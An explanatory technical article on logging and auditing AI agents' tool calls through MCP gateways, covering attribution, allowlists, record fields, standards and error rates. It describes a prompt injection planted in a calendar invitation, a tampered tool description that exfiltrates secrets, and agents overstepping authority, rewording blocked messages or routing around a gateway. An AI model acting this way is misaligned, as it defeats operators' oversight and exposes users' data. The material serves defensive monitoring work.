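# Audit logs of AI agent tool calls and their use in monitoring and restricting access

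## How agents call tools and where the calls are logged

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model's output can lead to actions. A language model alone produces only text, so an agent needs tools to read a calendar, query a database or send an email. Tools are functions that other software offers, each with a name, a description and a set of arguments. A tool call is one request to run a tool with given arguments, together with the response. Many organisations that deploy agents keep a log of tool calls, in which each entry is known as a call record. Engineers read these logs when a tool keeps failing, administrators read them when deciding which tools an agent may keep, and investigators read them after an agent has done something it should not have. How useful a log is to them depends on which software wrote it and how much information about the call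 reached that software.

The harness is the program that runs the loop and carries out the model's tool calls, so the model never accesses the calendar or the database directly. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as an algorithm. The harness builds a list of messages from its standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and passes the list to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call, the harness parses it, runs the tool, appends the result to the list and passes the list back to the model. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or when the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

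### MCP and the gateway

Agent frameworks used to have their own tool formats, so a tool's author had to write an adapter for each. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents find and call tools, replaced these with a common format. Software that offers tools under the standard is called an MCP server. The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes how a client inside the harness sends one kind of request to list a server's tools and another, containing a tool's name and arguments, to run one. The response to the second kind contains the tool's output and can flag an error.

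*Governed MCP* (2026) argues that a common format also lets one component mediate every tool call, whichever framework it came from. This component, the gateway, sits between agents and backends (the servers and services that carry out the calls) and can allow, refuse and record each call. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven gateway products and distinguishes those that present all the servers' tools in a single flat list from those that keep the servers separate and give the agent special tools for searching among them. Flat-list gateways put a server identifier in front of each tool name to distinguish, for example, two tools named "search" from different servers. The identifier also matters when someone later wants to sort the log by backend.

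*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a gateway for agents that operate Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. The gateway authenticates the agent and the user behind it, and checks each tool and its arguments against policy. It blocks tool servers that are unapproved or whose tool descriptions have changed since approval. It also cleans up responses before they reach the model, logs calls, and limits their rate. The paper presents a design and reports no measurements.

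### One call from start to finish

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces a tool call through an invented example. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the model proposes a call to a tool named `calendar.list`. In a deployment with a gateway, the harness sends the call there with a credential that identifies the caller. The gateway checks the call against an allowlist of the tools, and sometimes the arguments, that the agent may use, and refuses anything not on it. The calendar tool is listed, so the gateway records its decision and forwards the request to the calendar server. The server runs the query and returns the week's invitations through the gateway to the harness, which appends them to the message list for the model to read.

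One invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. The model proposes a call to `hr.get_salary`, and the enforcement point refuses it because nobody granted access to personnel data for a summary of meetings. The model then proposes `email.send` with an external recipient, and the enforcement point refuses that call too. No software has to recognise the sentence in the invitation as an attack, because the user did not delegate access to the salary tool or the power to send mail.

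The four parties to these calls hold very different parts of the story.

| Party | What reaches it | What it can write down | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The message list, including earlier tool results | Only text, which survives if the harness keeps it | Any knowledge of the backend beyond the response |
| Harness | The whole conversation, every proposed call, every response | A full transcript of the run | Independent knowledge of what the backend did |
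| Gateway | Tool name, arguments, caller's credential, response | The call, its own decision, the outcome | The user's request and the reasons for the call |
| Backend | The request and a credential | The change it made to its own data | The agent, the person and the task |

The gap in the gateway's row follows from the protocol's design. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host, the application that contains the client, and that servers receive only the context they need. A gateway beyond the client therefore receives calls without the conversation that led to them. The protocol also doesn't link one call to the next. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision removed sessions at the protocol level, so a gateway needs an identifier from elsewhere, such as one the harness attaches, to group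 calls by task.

A log may capture only part of a call. When MCP runs over HTTP, the client copies selected fields of each request into the message headers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, this lets gateways and monitoring tools route and inspect requests without parsing the body. A gateway that reads only the headers can log metadata, such as the call's tool and time, but little of the content, meaning the arguments and the response.

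Suppose the assistant in the example has a legitimate reason to send mail, and its operators have put the email tool on the allowlist. A gateway in front of the email service now receives a valid token and an outside recipient. Without more information about the task, it must either refuse all outside mail or let this message through, as Surapani and colleagues point out. The harness has both the invitation and the proposed email, so a check there could connect them, but a check in the harness is easier to evade. *Governed MCP* notes that the specification does not require the host to run a safety check before it calls a tool, and that nothing in the operating system stops an agent that controls the host process from skipping one. More generally, Surapani and colleagues say that moving a check from the model toward the resource gives it more power to enforce but less context. Records seem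 to involve the same trade-off, because the fullest account of a run comes from the software nearest to the agent, where it is harder to trust if the agent is the suspect.

### Whose name is on the call

A backend accepts or refuses a request based on a credential, usually a key or token sent with it. Often, many users and agents share the same credential. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which the MCP server holds the credentials for the databases and services behind it. Those systems authorise requests based only on the server's identity and cannot identify the agent that started them.

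When an agent changes a database, the database's log names the account that made the change. If engineers run their own scripts under the same account, the log doesn't show whether a model proposed a deletion or an engineer typed it. The key sent with a request shows only that the sender had the key. A personal blog, tianpan.co (2026), describes a scenario in which someone deletes a production resource through an agent, the log names the shared account, and the people responding to the incident cannot tell which person triggered the deletion.

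Giving the agent a person's own token does not solve this problem. The software vendor Stacklok warns in *MCP server authorization for downstream access* that the backend may then see an ordinary user's token with no clear trail showing that the request came through an MCP server. In that case, the log reads as if the person had acted directly. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* classes one version of this practice as an anti-pattern, in which a server accepts a client's token without checking that it was issued for that server and then passes it on to the service behind.

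Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. They regard such a call as more dangerous than an unauthenticated one because it passes every formal check and so looks legitimate. Podala Narasimha partly addresses this by building token exchange into the gateway. The gateway trades the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and the backend permits only what both may do. Without token exchange, the gateway's log may be the only one outside the harness that distinguishes the agent from the user, because the gateway handles the call before a single credential represents both.

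### Least privilege, allowlists and denials

The principle of least privilege is that every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. Surapani and colleagues trace it, along with the principle of complete mediation, to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 work on computer security. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access at the point of use.

It is hard to limit an agent to the permissions it needs, because it chooses its tools while it runs. With a conventional program, a reviewer can work out the necessary permissions from the functions called in the code. Most of an agent's value comes from its flexibility, which also tempts developers to give it a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Logs show which tools the agent has actually called, so they are an obvious guide to the permissions it needs.

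An allowlist puts least privilege into practice by refusing whatever it does not name, and it can do so at several levels. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) separates the decision to admit a server from the decision to authorise its tools. The host first verifies the server's signed credentials, then restricts it to a closed list of tools, and it appends every decision to allow, deny or warn to an audit log. However, a list of tool names cannot separate routine uses of a tool from disruptive ones. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of an application should run. Setting the number to three is routine, but setting it to zero takes the application offline, so the policy has to cover the argument as well as the name. Besides allowing and refusing calls, the gateway in Podala Narasimha's design suspends disruptive actions on live systems until an engineer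 approves the exact request.

A denial is a call that policy refused, as distinct from a call that the gateway allowed but the backend failed to complete. The agent gets no result in either case. If an analyst counts denials as errors, a tool's error rate (failed calls divided by attempted calls) jumps when an administrator tightens the rules, even though the tool works as well as before. The MCP specification separates protocol errors, such as an unknown tool or a malformed request, from tool execution errors, such as a failed request to an outside service or a date out of range. Neither list includes refusals by policy, so the gateway's operator has to label denials separately.

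### What people want from a log

Finding faults is the least demanding use of these logs. To check whether the calendar server times out more often than last week, an engineer needs the tool, backend, time and outcome of each call, but not why the agent made the call. If a few records are missing at random, the answer barely changes.

Administrators who set access rules also treat the absence of calls in the log as evidence. If an agent has not called the payroll tool in ninety days, removing the tool would be consistent with least privilege, unless the agent needs it to prepare the annual accounts. To conclude that an unused tool is unneeded, an administrator needs a log that covers every route by which the agent could reach it, over a period long enough to include rare work. Logged calls do not prove that an agent needs a tool either, since it may have called the tool merely because it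 was available.

Investigating misconduct is harder than either of the two earlier uses. An investigator needs one specific sequence of calls, in order, with the arguments, the responses and the identity behind them. Averages don't help, and a single missing or altered record may be the one that matters. The investigator must also consider that someone may have had a motive to distort the log, which is not a concern in the two earlier uses.

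### What counts as misbehaviour

If a call record shows that an agent emailed salary figures to an outside address, there could be at least four quite different explanations.

The agent may have made a mistake. For example, the user asked it to write to the payroll department, and the model filled in the wrong address. Podala Narasimha calls this "benign failure", which also includes feedback loops, such as an agent repeatedly restarting an application when the fault is in a downstream database. According to the paper, runaway loops are the most likely harm in practice because they need no adversary.

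Hostile text may instead have steered the agent, as in the calendar example. In this attack, called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and the model treats them as if they came from the user. Security researchers class it as a confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a program that has it to act for them.

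In a third story, the user told the agent to settle a pay dispute, and the agent sent the file to an outside adviser because that would help, though it had no permission to share it. Nobody had planted anything; the agent exceeded its authority to carry out its own task. This differs from a mistake because the action may work as intended. Surapani and colleagues connect the problem to training, which rewards agents for measurable stand-ins for what their designers wanted, so an agent's objective is a poor guide to what anyone has authorised.

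Finally, the backend's operator or an intruder may have set it up to deceive the agent. In one of Podala Narasimha's scenarios, an organisation approves a tool server, and months later the server's tool description changes to instruct the agent to read a secret and include it in a call to that server. An email server set up to deceive could also deliver the message to payroll as asked, return a truthful confirmation, and forward a copy elsewhere. The call record would contain no sign of the forwarding, because its response field holds only what the backend returned.

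A user may also ask the agent for something the user has no right to. This is misconduct by the user, though the record may look the same.

The email's log record alone may fit several of these explanations, which call for different responses. Disconnecting the server would help if it supplied false information, but if the model made a mistake, the model would need retraining. A sudden rise in denials may be a strong sign of an injection attempt in progress, as Podala Narasimha suggests, but removing a tool that the agent needs every day would produce a similar rise.

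### From record to rule and back

When an organisation uses its logs to restrict access, the gateway records calls, and a person or program reviews the records and changes the allowlist. The change can add or remove a tool, narrow the values allowed for an argument, or require approval. The gateway then enforces the new list and records the calls that follow, which are reviewed in turn.

Restricting an agent's access changes what later logs can show. Once an administrator removes a tool, the log contains only denied calls to it, which don't show whether the backend has since recovered or whether the calls would have done any harm. The agent may also respond to a denial by trying another tool or a route that bypasses the gateway, so fewer calls to the removed tool doesn't necessarily mean less of the forbidden activity. Worse, if reviewers treat past use as evidence of legitimate need, they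 will count any attack that went unnoticed while the gateway was recording as normal use, and the new allowlist will permit it.

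## What specifications say a call record should contain

In the pay dispute described earlier, an assistant emailed a salary file to an outside adviser without permission. A gateway in front of the mail server could have written a record like this constructed example. None of the published lists compared below includes all of the example's fields.

```json
{
  "received_at": "2026-09-14T09:12:31.204Z",
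  "agent": {"id": "office-assistant", "version": "3.2.0"},
  "on_behalf_of": "user:m.okafor",
  "session_id": "task-7781",
  "call_id": "call-06",
  "backend": "mail-server",
  "tool": "email.send",
  "tool_schema_sha256": "5d1e...a4",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "adviser@example.net",
    "subject": "Pay dispute",
    "attachment_sha256": "b7c0...19"
  },
  "decision": "allow",
  "reason_code": "tool_on_allowlist",
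  "policy_version": "mail-14",
  "outcome": "success",
  "duration_ms": 412,
  "response_sha256": "91fa...3c"
}
```

### What each field answers

The time shows the order of calls, but a gateway may handle a call and save the record later. The software vendor Boomi's gateway stores both times. In an example from Boomi's *MCP Gateway audit logs*, a request to list Slack channels happened 2.6 seconds before the gateway saved the entry. By default, the gateway writes to disk every five seconds, so a crash could presumably lose the records of the last few calls.

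The agent's identifier and version let an investigator check whether some behaviour began with an upgrade. The next field identifies the person the agent was working for, which a shared credential would not reveal. Some actions also need a second person's approval. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for gateways that control agents' access to applications, has separate fields for the user under whose identity the gateway reads or changes data and the operator who approved the action. If a log had only one user field, a manager who approved a deletion could be mistaken for the person who requested it.

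The session identifier groups the calls that belong to one task, and the call identifier lets an investigator find the same call in another log, such as the mail server's. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the grouping matters. An agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the message and sends it after a person approves the second version. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether it was routine or an attempt to get around the check.

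The record includes a hash of the tool's definition because a tool's description can change after approval. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. An investigator can compare the recorded hash with the hash of the version the organisation approved.

The arguments include an outside address, a subject line about pay and the fingerprint of an attachment, which are most of what an investigator would want to know about the call. Without them, the record would show only that the assistant sent an email and that policy allowed it.

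The decision, reason code and policy version record why the gateway let the email through. Reason codes are more informative when the gateway refuses a call. An OpenPort gateway always authenticates the credential first, then applies network rules and a rate limit, and then checks the agent's permissions, the data policy and the boundary between customers' workspaces, in that order. The reason code comes from the first check that fails, so `agent.scope_denied` shows that the credential was valid and the agent was within its rate limit but lacked a permission. It doesn't show whether the later checks would have failed too.

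Because OpenPort checks the rate limit before permissions, a count of permission denials can miss many forbidden requests. The reference version allows 240 requests a minute from each combination of key and network address. If an agent sent 1,000 forbidden requests in a minute from one key and address, the log would record roughly 240 as permission denials and the other 760 as rate-limited.

A permission check also can't catch a call that the agent's permissions allow but the user never asked for. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, add a separate check for such calls. In their example, a user asks for a summary of the current period's records, and the agent also has permission to export data, which it needs for other work. If the agent tries a bulk export, the gateway rejects the call with the code `agent.intent_tool_mismatch`. A reviewer who finds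 a cluster of these codes has reason to suspect a prompt injection or a model error, whereas a cluster of permission denials may only mean that an administrator forgot to grant a permission.

The policy version lets a reviewer judge a call by the rules in force at the time. Zhu, Wang and colleagues recommend saving the relevant policy settings with every request that awaits approval. Boomi's sample log file takes another route. When the configuration changes, the gateway writes out the permissions with a version number, and a reviewer can work out from the timestamps which version applied to a given call. (Boomi's own list of event types omits this entry.)

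Even the status field can be misread. In the sample event from Zhu and colleagues, an agent asks to delete a transaction permanently, the status is `denied` and the reason code is `agent.auto_execute_disabled`. The gateway has refused to delete the transaction immediately, but it has saved the request as a draft. If an operator later approves the draft, another record with the same draft identifier will show the deletion, so a denial doesn't always mean that the action was prevented. Retries can make a log appear to show more actions than took place. If an agent attaches a key to a request so that the gateway recognises a repeat, the gateway responds to the repeat with the earlier result and doesn't act again, which leaves two requests in the log for one deletion.

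If policy requires a person's approval, the record should also identify what the person approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) constructs a case in which a firm's document agent emails an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in its chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the firm's authorization server, which issues permissions to the agent, has no record of a permission covering that recipient and attachment. A field containing only "approved" would have made the email look proper. If the record included an identifier for the permission, an auditor could look it up on the server.

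Engineers use the outcome and duration to calculate error rates and find slow backends. The response can show what influenced the model, such as the planted sentence that `calendar.list` returned in the earlier example. An investigator who has only the hash of that response can confirm that a copy of it is genuine, but can't recover the planted sentence.

### How the published lists differ

OpenPort comes from a research group, and Boomi's list describes a product. Three other lists come from bodies that write industry-wide standards or guidance.

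The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is drafting a framework for identifying agents and authorising what they do. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) was the original proposal. In September 2026 an IETF working group replaced it with a draft called AI Identity Management System (AIMS). Section 11 of the July text (IETF, 2026) lists seven items that every audit event must record, and Zhao also counts seven in the September version.

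OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on agents. Risk ASI02 on the list is the misuse and exploitation of tools. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for monitoring data so that products from different vendors can exchange it.

| List | Kind of document | Fields it names | Does it include the arguments? |
|---|---|---|---|
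| OpenPort | Research specification | Event identifier and time; action, status and reason code; application and key; acting user and approver; request, draft and execution identifiers; network address and client software; short details | Only in part: the details can hold the tool's name and risk level, but should avoid full requests |
| AIMS, section 11 | IETF working draft | Agent; user or system represented; tool or resource; requested action and decision; time and correlation identifier; risk state; revocations and remedies, with their cause | Not required |
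| OWASP, ASI02 | Security guidance | Arguments that determine an action's effect, according to Zhao | Yes |
| OpenTelemetry | Naming conventions, in development | Call identifier, arguments and result, among others | Yes, but recording the chat history that contains them is optional |
| Boomi | Product documentation | Time of call and time of saving; tool; server; arguments; optional label for the agent | Yes |

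The most consequential omission is in the AIMS draft, which, as Zhao points out, requires a record of the requested action but not of the arguments that determine its effect. A log could meet this minimum by recording that a named agent, acting for a named user, asked to send an email at 09:12 and that policy allowed it. The entry could omit the adviser's address. A firm that requires a person to approve each recipient couldn't use this log to check whether any email complied.

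A deployment may record more than the minimum. The draft also contains a broader duty to monitor well enough to reconstruct the agent's behaviour afterwards, and reconstructing an email seems to require knowing its recipient. Zhao proposes that the list itself include the exact arguments an approval covers. I think this is the right fix, since implementers are likely to build what the list names.

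OpenPort omits full requests from the audit log to keep sensitive data out of it. For actions that change data, the draft should contain the full request, including the arguments, and the audit event includes the draft's identifier. An ordinary read creates no draft, so there may be no record of its arguments beyond the short details.

In a sample entry from Boomi's log, an agent labelled "Claude" requests the current time in Tokyo. The entry contains the tool, the server and the time zone, but no documented field shows whether the server answered, how long it took or which rule allowed the call. An engineer can use this log to count calls but not to calculate an error rate.

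OpenTelemetry has fields for both arguments and results, but the result field applies only when the tool ran successfully, so an error message has to go elsewhere. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), the project added details of tool calls in version 1.38 of its conventions and names for MCP data in version 1.39. The conventions for AI systems have since moved to their own repository. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still lists the entry for model calls as "development", so a team that builds reports on these names should expect some to change.

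A separate IETF draft on evidence of authorization notes that the July text leaves the format of the record to implementers. Two organisations could therefore follow the same list and still produce logs that are hard to compare. Another IETF draft, on auditing agents, divides the material differently, with separate records for actions, delegation and changes in authorization.

All these documents recommend fields for a call record, but none shows that those fields work. OpenPort's tests can show that a gateway returns the right codes, but not that the codes help an investigator find an attack sooner. Zhao states that nobody has tested the method in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The wider literature adds little. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, and found 33 that present attacks, defences or benchmarks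 but only three audits and two papers on operations.

### Coverage and fidelity

Nian, Yuan and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log captures what an agent did. The action coverage rate is the fraction of policy-relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the fraction of required fields that an auditor can recover for each logged action. In their example, an agent calls a database, and the log records the call but omits the query and the data returned, so it scores well on coverage and poorly on fidelity.

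Suppose the agent makes 40 such calls and the organisation requires five fields for each: the time, the agent, the database, the query and the returned data. If a log contains all 40 calls but only three of the required fields, its coverage rate is 40/40, or 1, and its record fidelity is 3/5, or 0.6. If a second log is missing ten calls but has all five fields for the other 30, its coverage rate is 0.75 and its fidelity is 1. The first log would suit an engineer who wants to know how often the agent uses the database. The second would be better for checking what the agent asked for, provided that the ten missing calls weren't the important ones.

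A missing field can limit a log's usefulness more than the average suggests. Suppose every query must include the number of the customer the agent is serving. No one can tell from a log without queries whether the agent followed this rule, however many entries the log has. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, compliance with the rule is undecidable from the log. In the example, a log that lacks only the query and a log that lacks only the time both have a fidelity of 0.8, but only the log that lacks the time can be used to check the rule.

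If an audit can't establish whether an action broke a rule, the action doesn't count as a violation. In Zhao's constructed case, the entry for one email lists no permission and has no correlation identifier, and the firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The permission may have existed. Zhao concludes that the audit can't establish whether the email broke the rule, and that losing the log is itself a failure of record-keeping.

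Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies. They treat a logging method as recording inputs and results only if it keeps the content, such as a tool's arguments and output, and not just identifiers, timestamps and a status. They caution that even a detailed log may not be enough evidence for a particular conclusion. Fidelity is easy to calculate because an auditor can count the fields in the log entries. The coverage rate depends on actions that may be missing from the log, so the auditor needs another source to count them.

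### The cost of keeping content

Logging the content of calls may help a detector find attacks, an effect that later experiments measure, but it also copies sensitive data into the log. The subject line in the example record reveals that someone is in a dispute about pay. The response to one database query may contain the details of thousands of customers, and if a tool takes a password as an argument, the log will contain the password. Someone who breaks into the log store can get, in one place, data that the organisation had kept in separate mail, calendar and personnel systems.

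Zhu, Wang and colleagues say that an OpenPort audit event must not contain credentials. When an agent exports transactions, the event should hold the number of rows and the policy settings, but not the transactions. Errors should be recorded as general categories, because the raw messages may include fragments of data. Engineers may keep fuller logs for debugging, but must store them separately, with different access rules. The agent's own credentials must not be enough to read the audit log. This rule is sensible because an agent with narrow tools could otherwise read about everyone else's tasks.

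An organisation that wants to record some of the content can reduce the risk in several ways, and the method it chooses affects what a reviewer can check about the adviser's address in the example.

The gateway redacts the address before it saves the record. OpenPort recommends that the log still name the redacted fields, so a reviewer can see that the email had a recipient but not who it was. With partial redaction, the gateway could remove "adviser" and leave "example.net", so the reviewer could still check whether the email left the organisation, which may be all that the policy requires. The rest of the address cannot be recovered, so the people who write the redaction rules have to guess which details future investigators will need.

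Hashing replaces the address with its fingerprint. The reviewer can still tell whether two emails went to the same address, or whether this one went to an address already under suspicion. In Zhao's case, hashes also let an auditor match the attachment in the agent's log with the one the mail gateway delivered, without storing the file in either log. But the reviewer can't tell whether the address was outside the organisation unless the gateway records that separately. Hashing is also weak protection for short, predictable values. Someone who steals the log can hash every address in the company directory and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into the hash stops a thief who lacks the key, but anyone who holds the key can still test guesses.

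Reviewers who have the key can still use encrypted content to answer any question they could answer from the unencrypted version. A thief who takes only the log can read just the metadata, which may still reveal who used the personnel database and when. This protection works only if the key is kept away from the log, and reviewers usually have to decrypt the content before searching it.

With short retention, the full log is readable only until it is deleted. Boomi keeps log files for 14 days by default. That is long enough for an engineer investigating yesterday's timeouts, but an administrator checking whether an agent has used the payroll tool in the past 90 days would find most of that period missing. A system can meet both needs by setting separate retention periods, for example two weeks for encrypted content and a year for metadata. Zhao similarly suggests that an independent record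 of an agent's actions keep only the fields that the check requires, with limits on access and retention.

### Legal duties and unfinished standards

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Zhao observes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them.

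Article 19 applies to providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and Article 26(6) applies to deployers, who use it. In the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, both must keep the automatically generated logs that they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If the Act covers a gateway's log, the operator would have to raise Boomi's default retention period from 336 hours to about 4,400.

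Under an amending regulation of July 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on the use or the product, so an agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify, while one that only summarises meetings probably wouldn't. The IETF draft creates no legal duty for either agent, even where it specifies that deployments "MUST" record something.

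Two standards on logging may eventually supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. According to Zhao, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 entered its current final-draft stage on 28 August 2026, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 was still under approval on 29 September.

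## What error rates by tool and backend show

The error rate for a given tool, backend, agent and period is the number of failed calls divided by the number of attempted calls. The result depends on which calls are counted as failures and which as attempts, so two engineers who do the arithmetic correctly on the same log can get 12% and 3% for the same database.

### Why calls fail

Suppose an assistant asks a customer database for one customer's record and doesn't get it. There are five common reasons.

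- The gateway denied the call.
- The database rejected the credential, for example because a token had expired.
- The model sent invalid arguments, such as a name where the tool expects a customer number.
- The database was unreachable or took longer than the time limit.
- The tool ran and reported an error of its own, for example that the customer's account is closed.

Distinguishing the reasons for errors matters because each needs a different remedy. An administrator can stop repeated denials by changing the policy, but a policy change will not fix an expired token or an overloaded database.

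Some failures are hard to classify. A database may have its own access rules and refuse a call that the gateway allowed, and the gateway will probably log that refusal as a tool error. Empty results are also ambiguous. *MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well models use MCP tools, lists them among the main causes of failed calls. That makes sense for its share-price tool, since a listed company has a price, but a search for customers with overdue invoices may correctly return nothing.

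### Errors inside successful responses

MCP's protocol errors and tool execution errors reach the gateway in different forms, and a gateway can easily miss the second kind. A protocol error has an `error` object with a numeric code in place of a result. A tool execution error arrives as an ordinary result in which the field `isError` is true. A misspelt column name in a database query might produce this constructed response:

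```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4127,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {"type": "text", "text": "Query failed: no column 'custmer_id'."}
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

In JSON-RPC, the message format that MCP uses, this is a successful response. *Errors*, Model Context Protocol's guide for developers who use the TypeScript library, describes tool errors the same way. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass these errors to the model so that it can correct the query and try again.

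A gateway that counts only dropped connections, HTTP error codes and protocol errors will record a failed query as a success if the failure is reported only through `isError` in the response body. To count it correctly, the gateway has to parse the body, not just the headers.

Even `isError` misses some failures. Fan and colleagues found servers that returned HTTP status 200, the code for success, with an error message about a failed search for a map location. They used a language model to judge whether each call had succeeded.

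Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, deliberately caused failures to see how MCP servers report them. Of 54 repositories sampled from the official MCP registry, 15 advertised a remote server, and ten of those servers accepted a connection. Low-risk test calls, such as a request for a nonexistent tool or an argument of the wrong type, produced 21 failures. Eight came back as protocol errors, ten as results with `isError` set, and three as apparent successes whose text described a failure. A gateway that counted only protocol errors would have missed 13 of the 21. Mehan recorded the responses after a Python client library had processed them, so a gateway might see a somewhat different split.

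Servers also differ in which form they use. Ten of the 21 failures were calls to nonexistent tools, which should produce protocol errors, but only five did. Invalid arguments used to be classed as protocol errors, but a proposal by Model Context Protocol moved them to results with `isError`, and the November 2025 revision of the specification lists them there (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Upgrading a server may therefore move some failures from one count to the other, even though the agents are making the same mistakes as before.

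Timeouts can also be missing from the gateway's log because they can be local to one program. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of a timeout inside a client library. If the harness abandons a query after 15 seconds and the database answers after 20, the harness will log a failure but the gateway may log a success.

The gateway must also classify the failures it finds. The standard fields did not identify the specific cause of any of Mehan's 21 failures, but the accompanying text did for 19. For example, the code `-32602` appeared for both unknown tools and invalid arguments. Mehan also examined 12 places where public server code constructs an error. All 12 put the explanation in text, and none used a standard error code.

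This is a problem for an organisation that keeps responses out of its log to protect personal data, because it also discards the causes of failures. The gateway could instead read the text as it passes, assign one of the five classes and save only the class. OpenTelemetry's conventions are less specific. In an issue about the server framework FastMCP, the developer strawgate reports that the conventions label every result with `isError` as `tool_error`, and that FastMCP did not yet set even that label.

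### One month of calls to four backends

In this constructed example, an organisation's agents use four backends for a month.

| Backend | Calls | Errors | Error rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calendar | 40,000 | 800 | 2% | 1.9% to 2.1% |
| Customer database | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% | 11.4% to 12.7% |
| File store | 2,000 | 60 | 3% | 2.3% to 3.8% |
| Payments | 12 | 3 | 25% | 8.9% to 53.2% |
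| All | 52,012 | 2,063 | 4.0% | |

Database calls fail at six times the rate of calendar calls, but the overall error rate is only 4.0% because about three-quarters of all calls go to the calendar. The overall rate also depends on how often agents call each backend. If they made half as many calendar calls the next month and every backend failed at the same rate as before, the overall rate would rise to 5.2%.

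The database accounts for 58% of the errors, but some of these may be calls that the gateway refused under its access policy and the database never received. If the gateway refused 900 of the 1,200 failed calls, measuring the database's reliability requires removing those 900 from both the errors and the attempts. That leaves 300 failures among 9,100 permitted calls, or 3.3%. The denial rate is a separate figure, 900 of 10,000 attempts, or 9%.

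An analyst can easily forget the second subtraction, which removes denials from the number of attempts. Here the mistake would make little difference, since 300 of 10,000 is 3.0%, which is close to the correct rate. But for a tool with 1,000 attempts, 900 denials and 50 failures, the analyst would report a failure rate of 5% when half of the 100 permitted calls had failed.

### How much twelve calls can show

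Payments has the highest error rate but only 12 calls. A confidence interval expresses how uncertain the rate is. For *k* failures in *n* calls, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval at 95% has these limits:

```text
[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)
```

For three failures in 12 calls, this gives (0.410 ± 0.293) / 1.320, or about 9% to 53%. The payments tool's true failure rate could be slightly lower than the database's apparent error rate before the analyst removed the denials, or it could be as high as half. With 30 failures in 120 calls, the rate would still be 25%, but the interval would narrow to between 18% and 33%.

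The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small counts. If all 12 payments had succeeded, it would give an error rate of 0% with an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 24%.

Both formulas assume that calls fail independently and with the same probability. Three attempts to pay the same invoice with an expired card would break that assumption. Mehan raises the related problem that the 21 induced failures come from only ten servers and aren't a random sample, so the paper reports counts first and puts the intervals in its supplementary material. With three failed payments, an administrator would probably learn more by reading the records than by calculating anything.

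### Retries, tasks and agents

An agent that receives an error often tries again, so the log may contain several failures for one piece of work. The 300 failures among the 9,100 permitted database calls give an error rate of 3.3% by call, but the share of queries that never got an answer depends on the retries. If the agents tried 60 impossible queries five times each, the calls represent 8,860 distinct queries, of which 60 failed, or 0.7%. If 300 queries failed once and succeeded on the second attempt, every query eventually got an answer.

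The number of retries depends partly on the model. Mehan had two small models choose what to do after each of the 21 failures, with five trials per failure. Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters, needlessly repeated the failed call in one of its 105 decisions. Qwen 3.5, with 0.8 billion, did so in 24, which led to 48 extra calls because the simulator let it keep trying. A log would contain 106 failed calls for Llama and 153 for Qwen, although both started from the same 105. Mehan warns against applying these figures to deployed agents, but they show how changing the model could raise a tool's error rate even if the tool stays the same.

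Retries can also do damage. If a payment call times out after the payment has gone through, a second attempt could pay the invoice twice. HTTP has a standard header that servers can use to specify how long to wait before retrying. An ordinary MCP tool result has no field for the delay or for whether a retry is safe, and none of the 21 failures in Mehan's sample gave this information in its text either. However, the sample contained no timeouts or half-finished operations, where the information would matter most.

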